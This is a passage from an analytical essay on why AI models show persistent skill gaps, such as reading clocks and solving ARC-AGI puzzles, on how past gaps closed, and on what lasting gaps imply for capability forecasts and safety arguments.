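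Hu and colleagues argue that the model sorts dials too much by appearance and too little by what they show. They added a training objective that groups pictures with the same reading and spaces the others by how much their readings differ, and the model's score rose from 77% to 90%. The gain could come from the new objective, which would point to a limited learning method, or from the many additional dials the model saw during retraining. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare the retrained model with a copy trained on the same pictures with an ordinary objective.

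The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that changing the reasoning budgets of the first models tested on ClockBench made little difference. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B scored 39.4% and the Thinking version only 14.4%, though the two versions also differ in their training. Size also seemed to matter little, since GPT-5 Mini scored 8.9% and GPT-5 at high effort scored 11.1%. These results would make sense if the models never received a clear picture of the clock hands.

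The same does not hold for every simple visual task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked models which way the symbols on an eye-test chart pointed. On identical charts, Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% in Fast mode to 96.6% in Thinking mode, while GPT's fell slightly, from 97.0% to 93.3%. Unless Thinking mode also let Grok enlarge the chart, Grok must have received the information it needed in both modes and used it badly in Fast mode. The prompt's wording made an even larger difference for Claude, which scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shorter one.

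The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but far less accurately when it stops short. Hour hands usually stop short, which may be one reason models read them less accurately than minute hands. This result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a model could fail to extend the pointer's line to the labels either for lack of practice or because its image encoder loses the exact angle.

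#### The same pictures, a different encoding

In the cleanest test of design, image generators draw clocks rather than read them. They can produce a convincing clock but tend to set it to about 10:10. *It's Always 10:10* (2026) found that reference images overcame this tendency, while changing the written prompt had much less effect. The generators could evidently draw other times, so part of the problem lies in how they receive the request.

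In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old open image generator, on 10,406 pictures of clocks. The pictures covered 712 of the 720 possible times and did not favor 10:10. When the fine-tuned model was given the time as ordinary text, fewer than 1% of its clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position.

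In their own version, the generator receives the angle θ of each hand as a pair of numbers:

(sin θ, cos θ)

The pair changes smoothly all the way around the dial, while a single number jumps between 359 degrees and 1 degree, even though those are almost the same direction. With the pairs, each program read between 63% and 78% of the clocks correctly.

That version also had other advantages over the text version, including training on where each hand belonged in the picture. A narrower comparison kept those advantages, along with the same data and network, and changed only the encoding of the two angles, from pairs to single numbers. Accuracy, based on GPT-5.6's readings of the clocks, fell from 72% to 0.2%, so the encoding determined whether the generator could learn the task.

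Güzelant and colleagues also had to read thousands of generated clocks. They used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and ItsAboutTime, a small network that other researchers had trained specifically to read clocks. On quarter hours, such as 3:15, GPT-5.6's readings matched the requested time in 72% of the pictures, Opus 5's in 63% and ItsAboutTime's in 78%. On other times, the match rate fell to 51% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Opus 5, but stayed at 78% for ItsAboutTime.

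If the pictures were equally accurate in both cases, the two general models were much worse at less common times, while ItsAboutTime, a far smaller network with suitable training, was not. That fits the data explanation well. But ItsAboutTime also has a different architecture, and quarter hours are easier to read because the minute hand points straight at a numeral.

### Small networks with known rules

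Researchers who train a small network on an artificial task can know the data, the rules and the correct answer to every question. They do not know everything that GPT-5.6 trained on or what it computes to reach an answer.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, used a game that takes two steps to predict. In each round, the network reads four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A high total (24 or more) turns a hidden switch on, a low total (12 or less) turns it off, and anything in between leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next round:

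| Switch | Next total is low | Next total is in between | Next total is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network has to predict these odds, and nobody tells it about totals or switches. Suppose slot 1 totals 36 in one round and 13 in each of the next three. The switch is still on, so the next total is more likely to be high than low. If the first total had been 8, the odds would be reversed, even though the last three rounds would be the same.

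On ordinary games, the networks were almost perfect. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that had perfect information about the current round but ignored the past. Tsiokos then constructed histories in which up to eight in-between rounds followed a high or low round. On the worst of these, the network predicted as if the switch were in the wrong position, and its odds were off by about 0.25, the entire difference between the two rows of the table. Long histories of this kind hardly affect the average, because eight in-between rounds in a row occur only about once in 65,000 tries.

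Tsiokos also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the five totals from each network's internal state. The probes recovered the total in slot 1 for 97% to 98% of the boards, but the totals in the other slots for only 5% to 10%. Before training, they had recovered those other totals for 24% to 37% of the boards, so training had made the unneeded totals harder to read. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any of the five slots could matter, the probes recovered all five totals for 88% to 95% of the boards. The networks learned to represent the totals that their training rewarded, much as the data explanation would predict.

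Other results are harder to explain by data. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact totals, so that they did not need to add. When each possible total had its own on/off input, three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 of the 24,435 possible boards. Three networks that received the totals as ordinary numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. Networks that received no totals misread 58, 328 and 87, so providing the totals as ordinary numbers did not clearly help.

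Even with the better encoding, only one of the three networks met all of Tsiokos's standards for reliable prediction, though the other two narrowly missed. Most misreadings occurred on boards near the cutoffs, and extra training on those boards did not consistently fix the misreadings.

The learning method could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took three networks that added perfectly and trained them further on prediction alone. After one weight update, they got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 sums right. When Tsiokos kept the prediction training from changing the part of each network that did the adding, they still got every sum right.

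These networks had only about 40,000 adjustable numbers, and Tsiokos trained three of them for each condition. The experiments show that rewards, encoding and learning method can each cause failures in a single system, which makes it less plausible that every gap in a large model has one cause. They do not show how much each contributes to miscounting or misread clocks, and Tsiokos calls extending them to larger systems "a test to run". Researchers could begin by probing open-weight models that misread a clock to see whether the models internally represent the angle of its hand.

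The network that misread 58 boards and the one that misread 328 differed only in their random starting points and the random order of their training. Developers rarely train a frontier model several times, so some differences between two models may also be due to chance. But chance cannot explain a gap that lasts for generations of models at several companies.

Bhatia's 15-puzzle network, which solved scrambled boards but failed on nearly finished ones, is more like a language model. On 2,996 of the 3,000 scrambled boards, it made exactly the moves that the program that generated its training examples would have made, so it had learned that program's method very well.

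This is probably because none of its million random starting boards was so close to the solution. IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes supporting evidence from the board game Othello, where models trained on random moves understood the game better than models trained on strategic play, because random moves led to many more situations.

Yet Bhatia's data contained the final move a million times, once at the end of each solution. Just before that move, the board was one step from solved, but the text gave only the starting board and a long list of moves, from which a reader could work out the current position. No example started with a nearly solved board, and what the network had learned about endings did not carry over to problems that did.

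Researchers could test this interpretation by cutting each solution into pieces and writing out the board at the start of each piece. The new training set would contain the same games and moves, but it would include starting boards at every distance from the solution. If the network then solved the easy boards, its earlier failure would have come from how the data was presented rather than from a lack of new games.

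Large language models' training data cover most subjects in many forms, so these models are less likely to have such an extreme blind spot. The mechanism could still affect them where a skill appears in only one context in the training data.

### Scarce for which learner?

Bhatia's network had a million examples of the last move if it kept track of the board, but practically none if it tied its moves to their place in the text.

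A new architecture may close a gap that comes from thin data if it can learn from fewer examples. This is a problem for the table of predictions, according to which a new architecture should have little effect on such a gap. The encoding that Güzelant and colleagues introduced closed a gap of this kind in clock drawing. Their 10,406 pictures were plenty for a generator that received the time as pairs of numbers, though too few for one that received it as text.

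In the quantization model, the threshold τ can differ between designs as well as between skills. Suppose the data contain 20,000 useful pictures of clocks and the design needs a million. A developer can collect 50 times as many pictures or find a design that needs a fiftieth as many. Someone who sees the first remedy work will blame scarce data and someone who sees the second work will blame the architecture, though both are describing the same shortfall.

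Whether a failure counts as a data problem therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is what it brings to the task. People bring a lot, including what an interviewee in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* calls "a few evolutionary priors". A person who knows that clock hands are rigid objects that turn around a center needs very few examples to read a distorted dial.

Some failures are still caused by the architecture rather than the data. No number of examples will let a model exceed a proven limit on what its depth allows it to compute in a single pass, or distinguish two pictures for which its image encoder produces identical outputs.

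The remedies also differ in scope. More pictures of clocks may help only with clocks, whereas a design that needs fewer examples of many tasks could close gaps that nobody has noticed. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay on the limits of language models, describes failures that its author expects companies might fix quickly. The author would not change their mind even if later models passed every published example. That standard is too strict if the fix also works on held-out variants, but success on the published examples alone could well come from a patch.

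### Counting the examples each design needs

Researchers can directly measure how many examples each model design needs. For clock reading, they could write a program that draws clocks at known times in hundreds of styles, and set aside some styles, such as distorted dials and thin hands, for testing only. They would then train several designs on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million pictures. All the designs should start from the same pre-training data, with a known number of clocks in it, because a model that has already seen many clocks will seem to learn quickly.

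The table shows invented results for three designs, as the percentage of clocks in unfamiliar styles that each reads correctly.

| Training pictures | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 61 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 62 | 90 | 30 |
| 1 million | 90 | 94 | 32 |

Design A needs a million pictures to match the human baseline of about 90%, and design B needs 100,000. If only 100,000 pictures are available, only A lags, and its lag can be blamed equally well on its data or its design. Design C's score has almost stopped rising, so more pictures of the same kind would probably not be enough. Researchers should then add pictures in more styles. If C's score still did not rise, that would be strong evidence that its design limits it.

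The experiment also needs a comparison task, such as reading bar charts. If A needs ten times as many examples as B for charts too, then B learns faster in general, and the difference between them does not explain the lag on clocks in particular. The design explains that lag well only if A's disadvantage is much greater on clocks than on charts.

The experiment would take 72 training runs to cover every combination of three designs, four amounts of data, two tasks and three random starting points. Researchers could afford that many runs with small open models but not with frontier ones, so they would have to check whether the ratio between two designs stays roughly constant as models get larger. If a tenfold advantage shrank to twofold in larger models, it would matter little at the frontier.

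Güzelant and colleagues have run part of such an experiment, but with only one amount of data. The text version scored under 1% after training on 10,406 pictures. It might need ten times as many pictures, or a thousand times as many, or it might never learn to set the hands. Training both versions again on 100,000 and a million pictures would narrow this down.

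## Which past gaps closed, and what closed them

Such experiments are still rare, so people often judge a gap by its age instead. If successive models have failed at a task for years, people conclude that something fundamental is in the way. Several old gaps have since closed, so we can check how reliable this reasoning is.

### Arithmetic

In July 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, which argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, they had OpenAI's GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

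OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) tested GPT-3 on sums written in digits. It got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, 25% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues found fewer than 1% of the three-digit additions in the training data, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. But it got most five-digit additions wrong, whereas a child who can add three-digit numbers can usually add five-digit ones by the same method.

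Larger models did better. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion got only about half of the two-digit additions right. Writing out the steps also helped. Models trained to write down each column and carry could add numbers somewhat longer than any in their training examples (Nye et al., *Show Your Work*, 2021). Long multiplication took longer to improve. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and almost none with much longer numbers. Code tools and the reasoning models of late 2024 largely solved the problem in practice.

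In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) showed that neither size nor architecture had been the obstacle, at least for numbers of moderate length. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 network more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, on multiplications with all the steps written out, then gradually removed the steps from the examples. The network could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing anything down first. With ordinary training, it could not get beyond four digits.

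### Five years of ARC-AGI-1

In 2019, François Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and the other from after it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Language models hardly improved on ARC-AGI for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Programs that tried out large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. Chollet argued that language models improved so little because they store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new program when a task is unfamiliar.

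In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, at a cost of about $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The average person scores 76%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), although the average is lower on some sets of puzzles.

Chollet wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got these results by applying more compute to GPT-4. The claim about compute has held up well. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, came out two months later and scored only about 10%. The claim about architecture is true only if "architecture" means the design of the whole system. As far as outsiders know, o3 was still a transformer, and the main changes were reinforcement learning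 on chains of thought and far more computation per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 was a different model. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that this version scored 53.0% at medium effort, which was still ten times GPT-4o's score.

A second method was closing the gap at the same time. The leading systems in the 2024 competition trained a small model further on each test puzzle's examples before answering. During that competition, the best score by a system running offline rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). So the flat scores of 2020 to 2024 reflected a limit of large models that had fixed weights and answered almost immediately. Some developers removed that limit by changing the weights for each puzzle, and others by training models to reason for longer.

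### ARC-AGI-2 in twenty months

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. Before its launch in March 2025, Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. At medium effort, o3 scored 3.0%. People averaged 60%, which was lower than he expected.

The table shows how scores rose. The competition entries ran offline on limited hardware and were tested on different hidden puzzles than the commercial models were, so the two groups' scores are not exactly comparable.

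| Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from the company Poetiq | 54 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25 |

In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared seven systems and found that each lost between 23% and 77% of its ARC-AGI-1 score on ARC-AGI-2, whatever its size, cost or design. The survey called this drop a universal "performance cliff" and attributed it to puzzles that combine more than two or three steps, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with each step. Four months later, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a loss of 5%.

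Harnesses closed part of the gap before the models did. In February, the AI company Imbue (2026) reported that a harness that repeatedly revised candidate solutions raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 34.0% to 61.4%, about the average person's level.

The offline competition shows most clearly what closed the gap, because its hardware limits stayed tight while the winning score rose from 24% to 91%. Faisal reports that four entrants passed 85%, including Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Two other entries document which changes helped. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) started from the model that had won in 2025, a small network that writes out answer grids directly. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average score from 29.0% to 31.7%, and better scheduling on the graphics cards raised it to 33.1%. Training on 95,993 artificial puzzles,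 which they built from 12,000 rules, gave no further improvement.

Switching to newer general-purpose models helped much more. With the open-weight reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B, Nguyen and Trinh raised their score from 26.8% to 44.0%. Most of this gain came from how they ran the model. For example, they gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and they had the model write a program that software could check against the puzzle's examples. The final score was close to the 42.4% that ARC Prize had measured for the unmodified model with no time limit, so the procedure mainly helped the model use an ability it already had. Their best result, 56.7%, came from another open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

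Frieder reached 87.2% with the same model, apparently on the same hidden puzzles. Frieder's system has several agents separately write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The 30-point difference between two teams using the same model shows how much depended on the software and any further training. ARC Prize (2025) had partly predicted this a year earlier, writing that the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem. It expected that matching the score efficiently would still require new scientific ideas, but Frieder's system ran on four modest graphics cards for twelve hours.

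### Trick questions and long inputs

SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of which contain a trick. Nine people averaged 83.7%. In late 2024, the best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By the autumn of 2025, before the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the best models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all scored between 60.0% and 62.4%. All four were about 22 points below the human average, which looked very much like a shared limit.

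Gemini 3 Pro then scored 76.4% in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 81.9% in June 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro had reached 86.5%, according to the software company Tabbit. The models have probably caught up with the average person, but it isn't clear that they do better. The human average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its standard error is at least 2.5 points.

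No single change explains why this gap closed. Reasoning training was not enough by itself, since o1-preview already had it, and scores then rose over successive releases. The improvement seems to extend beyond SimpleBench, because the best models also answered nearly all of the simple text questions in Humanity's First Exam. But in May 2026, models still missed some trick questions, including some that people also fall for. Epoch AI noted that month that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one from an old mathematics test, and that some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned.

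GraphWalks tests whether a model can keep track of a very long input. The input lists connections between many points with meaningless names, and the model has to identify which points it can reach from a given start in a set number of steps. When OpenAI introduced the test in April 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 19% on inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4, according to the online summary *Claude Mythos Preview*.

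The size of the jump depends on the comparison. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Mythos at the same 80.0% but Opus 4.6 at 61.5%, probably because it mixes results for different input lengths. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at many other things, including olympiad mathematics, so a broad advance is more likely than a special fix. GraphWalks was also never a clear sinkhole. A short program solves it easily, and no one has measured how well people trace connections through a text as long as several novels.

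### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Scores that fall as models grow look like even stronger evidence of a deep limit than flat scores. In 2022, researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered prizes for tasks with this pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes.

One winning task asks whether a person made the right decision. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and wins. The decision was bad, but larger models increasingly judged it by the result. The prompt encouraged this mistake because the good decisions in its worked examples had all turned out well.

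The trend soon reversed on many of the tasks. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM, which had used five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, scores fell with model size at first and then rose again in the largest model. Scores rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four. They suggest that medium-sized models could pick up the misleading pattern but could not yet do the real task. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got every question about bets right.

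Greater scale reversed some, but not all, of the trends that had seemed established in smaller models. Wei and colleagues found that a worked example or a chain of thought helped with some of the rest.

### General improvement or local patch

ARC-AGI-2 works as a held-out variant of ARC-AGI-1 because it requires the same kind of reasoning on unfamiliar rules. By this standard, o3's progress in 2025 was mostly specific to ARC-AGI-1, since its score fell from 53.0% on the first version to 3.0% on the second, while people's fell only from 76% to 60%. The leading models of late 2026 have closed the gap on both versions, but some weaker ones have not. According to ARC Prize, Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026, about as well as the average person, but 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

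Even the hidden puzzles are partly familiar to the models. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits and does not mention ARC or colors, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses. It had evidently seen many ARC puzzles in training. ARC Prize believes this familiarity helps models with hidden puzzles that resemble public ones, but cannot tell how much. The Decoder likewise attributes models' success on ARC-AGI-1 to relentless optimization by AI companies.

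*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models that solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can use its rule in other ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge which of five new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models from early 2026 solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of them.

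A model with an independent 87% chance of passing each test would pass all five only half the time, so this result is less damaging than it looks. Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Most of the failures therefore came from inconsistency, and only a few from an inability to transfer the rule to a new use.

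On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made by hand, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time, which suggests they relied partly on familiar puzzles. But two or three colleagues checked only that people could solve the original form of each puzzle, so nobody knows how often people would pass all five tests. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort. The results show that skill on ARC-AGI-1 in early 2026 was less reliable and less general than the headline scores implied, but they don't show how far models trailed people.

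### Predictions of permanent failure

Like Bender and Koller, Yann LeCun argued that a failure was permanent. In January 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He argued that no text explains this because everyone knows it. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily. Models may have learned LeCun's own example from online discussions of it, but they could also handle new versions.

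In a *New York Times* essay of March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". They argued that these systems, because they cannot explain the rules of syntax, may well misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers soon found that ChatGPT could explain the sentence correctly.

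In *LLMs Can't Plan* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued more precisely that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it cannot be searching through possible plans, and what looks like planning must be approximate recall. Their main test was Blocksworld, in which a planner has to restack blocks in a given order. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic but replaces the words, so that a plan might involve "feasting" instead of unstacking. Ordinary language models solved up to about 63% of Blocksworld problems and almost no Mystery Blocksworld problems, as expected if they were relying on recall.

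The same group tested o1-preview in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Memorized answers could not explain such a large improvement on the disguised problems, but the remaining 45-point gap shows that familiar wording still mattered a great deal.

Defenders can reply that these predictions were about models that only predict text and answer immediately, not models with reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and code tools. This reply works well for Chollet and Kambhampati, who had said what was missing and saw results improve when developers supplied something like it. It does not help LeCun much, since he ruled out any amount of further training on text, or Bender and Koller, since GPT-3 was a pure language model and could add three and five. Bender and Koller can still say that their main claim was about meaning rather than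 correct answers, but then correct answers no longer count as evidence for or against it.

Another reply is that each closed gap was too narrow to matter. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected to o3's success because a solver of ARC-AGI-1 can exploit a problem someone else has laid out and never has to explore. That description of the benchmark was fair, and the objection could be tested on ARC-AGI-3, which does require exploration. Models went from near zero to near-perfect scores on it within six months, although they needed a suitable harness.

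The record of predictions is selective, because people remember a confident "never" that failed better than a modest forecast that came true. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one such correct forecast in December 2022, when he predicted that GPT-4 would still make up facts and reason unreliably.

Four years of flat scores on ARC-AGI-1 gave good reason to expect that larger models of the same kind would keep failing, but little reason to expect the same of the next kind of language model.

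### Open gaps and forgotten ones

Some gaps remain despite the same improvements. Models were already bad at counting objects in pictures when CLIP appeared in January 2021 and still were in late 2026, after reasoning training, code tools and several new generations of models. The furniture-manual test was also unsolved in May, and agents were still poor at choosing research ideas. By contrast, models began to learn from repeated play of *Earthborne Rangers* within months of Epoch AI's first negative results.

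People tend to forget gaps once they close. Hardly anyone now mentions that language models could not add three and five. The failures that come to mind are the ones that remain, so AI's weaknesses look more permanent than they are. A conclusion can also stay published after the evidence stops supporting it, as on SimpleBench's website. When the best score was 41.7%, the site included the conclusion that memorized knowledge and approximate reasoning are "not always enough to answer basic questions just yet". The same sentence was still there when the best score was 81.9%, less than two points below the human average.

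Benchmark makers add to this impression by replacing solved tests with unsolved ones. ARC Prize does this openly, and aims to keep finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until none are left. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Leading models scored 5% or less on the newest version at the time in 2024, spring 2025 and spring 2026, so someone who looked only at those scores might have concluded that nothing had changed.

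Estimates of how long gaps last can be biased if they use only open gaps or only closed ones. Suppose ten new gaps appear every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts ten years. Eventually, 19 gaps are open at any time, and ten of them are the ten-year kind. Researchers who looked only at open gaps might conclude that most gaps last a decade, although 90% close within a year. But if they had kept records for only nine years and looked only at closed gaps, every gap on their list would have lasted one year.

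### How long gaps last

The table shows roughly how long each gap lasted. A gap counts as closed once models do about as well as the average person or, where there is no human baseline, get most questions right.

| Gap | First low score | Closed | Lifetime | Probable cause of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | May 2020 | Late 2024 | About 4 years | Written steps, reasoning training, code tools |
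| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | December 2024 | Over 4 years | Reasoning training and more computation per puzzle |
| Judging bets by their results | 2022 | March 2023 | Under 1 year | Larger models, perhaps with better training |
| SimpleBench | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 | Under 2 years | Unclear; gradual progress |
| GraphWalks, long inputs | April 2025 | April 2026 | 1 year | Unclear; probably a broad advance |
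| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | February 2026 | Under 1 year | Better reasoning models and harnesses |
| Counting objects in pictures | January 2021 | Still open | Nearly 6 years so far | – |

The closed gaps lasted between several months and about four and a half years, and the more recent ones closed faster. This isn't enough to estimate a rate, because there are too few cases and they are famous ones rather than a random sample. The start dates also depend on when someone built the test. GPT-3 would surely have failed ARC-AGI-2 in 2020, so the underlying weakness lasted closer to six years than to one.

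Effort has also grown. The ARC Prize competition had 1,430 teams in 2024, while the two 2026 competitions had 8,466. AI companies also began reporting ARC scores when they released new models. A 2019 benchmark that large companies mostly ignored for years is not comparable with one they started working on immediately.

The closures are also not independent. The gaps in long multiplication, Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-1 all closed in the last months of 2024, largely because of reasoning training, so the three cases are little more than one piece of evidence about how often developers find a way past a limit. All three gaps were still open in August 2024, and no one could have told from their ages that they were about to close.

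## What a lasting gap implies for forecasts and safety

How long a gap has lasted is a poor guide to when it will close, yet many forecasts and safety claims rely on gaps staying open. For example, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low because its models could not replace even entry-level researchers. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated the work.

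An argument from a weakness to slow progress, or to low risk, needs four premises:

1. Leading models fail at some task X, even with a good harness and suitable prompts.
2. They will keep failing at X for as long as the forecast covers.
3. The outcome in question, such as faster research or a cyberattack, requires X.
4. Nobody will supply X in another way, for instance with a tool or human help.

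Faulty tests can undermine premise 1, and earlier gaps have closed, which casts doubt on premise 2. Even if each of the four premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. METR's objection concerns premise 3, because research can speed up without a model that could replace a researcher.

### The weakest part sets the pace

The best support for premise 3 is a piece of arithmetic known as Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much a faster component will help. Suppose a job takes 100 hours. AI does 90 hours of the work twenty times as fast but is no help with the other 10. The 90 hours shrink to 4.5, so the job now takes 14.5 hours and goes about 6.9 times as fast. Even if the 90 hours shrank to nothing, the other 10 would remain, so the job could never go more than ten times as fast. In general, if a share p of a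 job speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays the same,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

A forecaster who noticed only the twentyfold improvement would greatly overestimate its effect. Further progress on the strong part also has diminishing returns. Making that part 100 times as fast, instead of 20, raises the overall speedup only from 6.9 times to 9.2 times.

But by the same arithmetic, developers and customers have much more reason to fix the weak part once AI speeds up the rest of the job. Before AI arrives, halving the 10 hours that the weak part takes saves 5% of the total time. Once the rest takes only 4.5 hours, the same improvement saves more than a third.

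### Ways around a weakness

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the job in the same way. Suppose the 10 hours consist of counting boxes in photographs of a warehouse. The owner could put a barcode on every box and scan them all in an hour. The job would then take 5.5 hours and go 18 times as fast, even if models were no better at counting.

Such workarounds are harder to find when the weakness is judgement. A warehouse owner knows the boxes need counting, but a model that cannot tell a promising idea from a weak one may not detect that it needs help. The Second Thoughts essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (about early 2025) lists deciding when and to whom to escalate a problem among the tasks AI would struggle with.

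*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests both arguments on paid work. AI agents attempted 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeded only if human judges considered its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

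The bottleneck argument explains the low starting point well, since one bad part can spoil a whole project. Suppose every project has ten parts, and an agent has the same independent chance of getting each one right. A score of 2.5% then means a 69% chance per part, and a score of 41.3% means a 92% chance. The agents' chance of getting each part right would have risen by only a third, while their score rose more than sixteenfold. The 2025 score therefore made agents look further from useful work than they were.

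The rise is also evidence against the idea that a known weakness must limit performance on every task. Models were poor at counting objects in pictures throughout this period, so for at least 41% of the projects, either the weakness didn't matter or the agent found a way around it. The scores don't show which, because agents can write code and use other software. A missing skill could still be a bottleneck in the other 59%, and if most of those projects need the same one, scores will level off well below 100%. The projects also come with a complete brief, so the index is weak evidence of how agents would do in jobs where the hard part is finding out what the client wants.

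### A weakness hidden behind a strength

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a less favorable view of workarounds. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It separately scores ten abilities from a leading psychological theory, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
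| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

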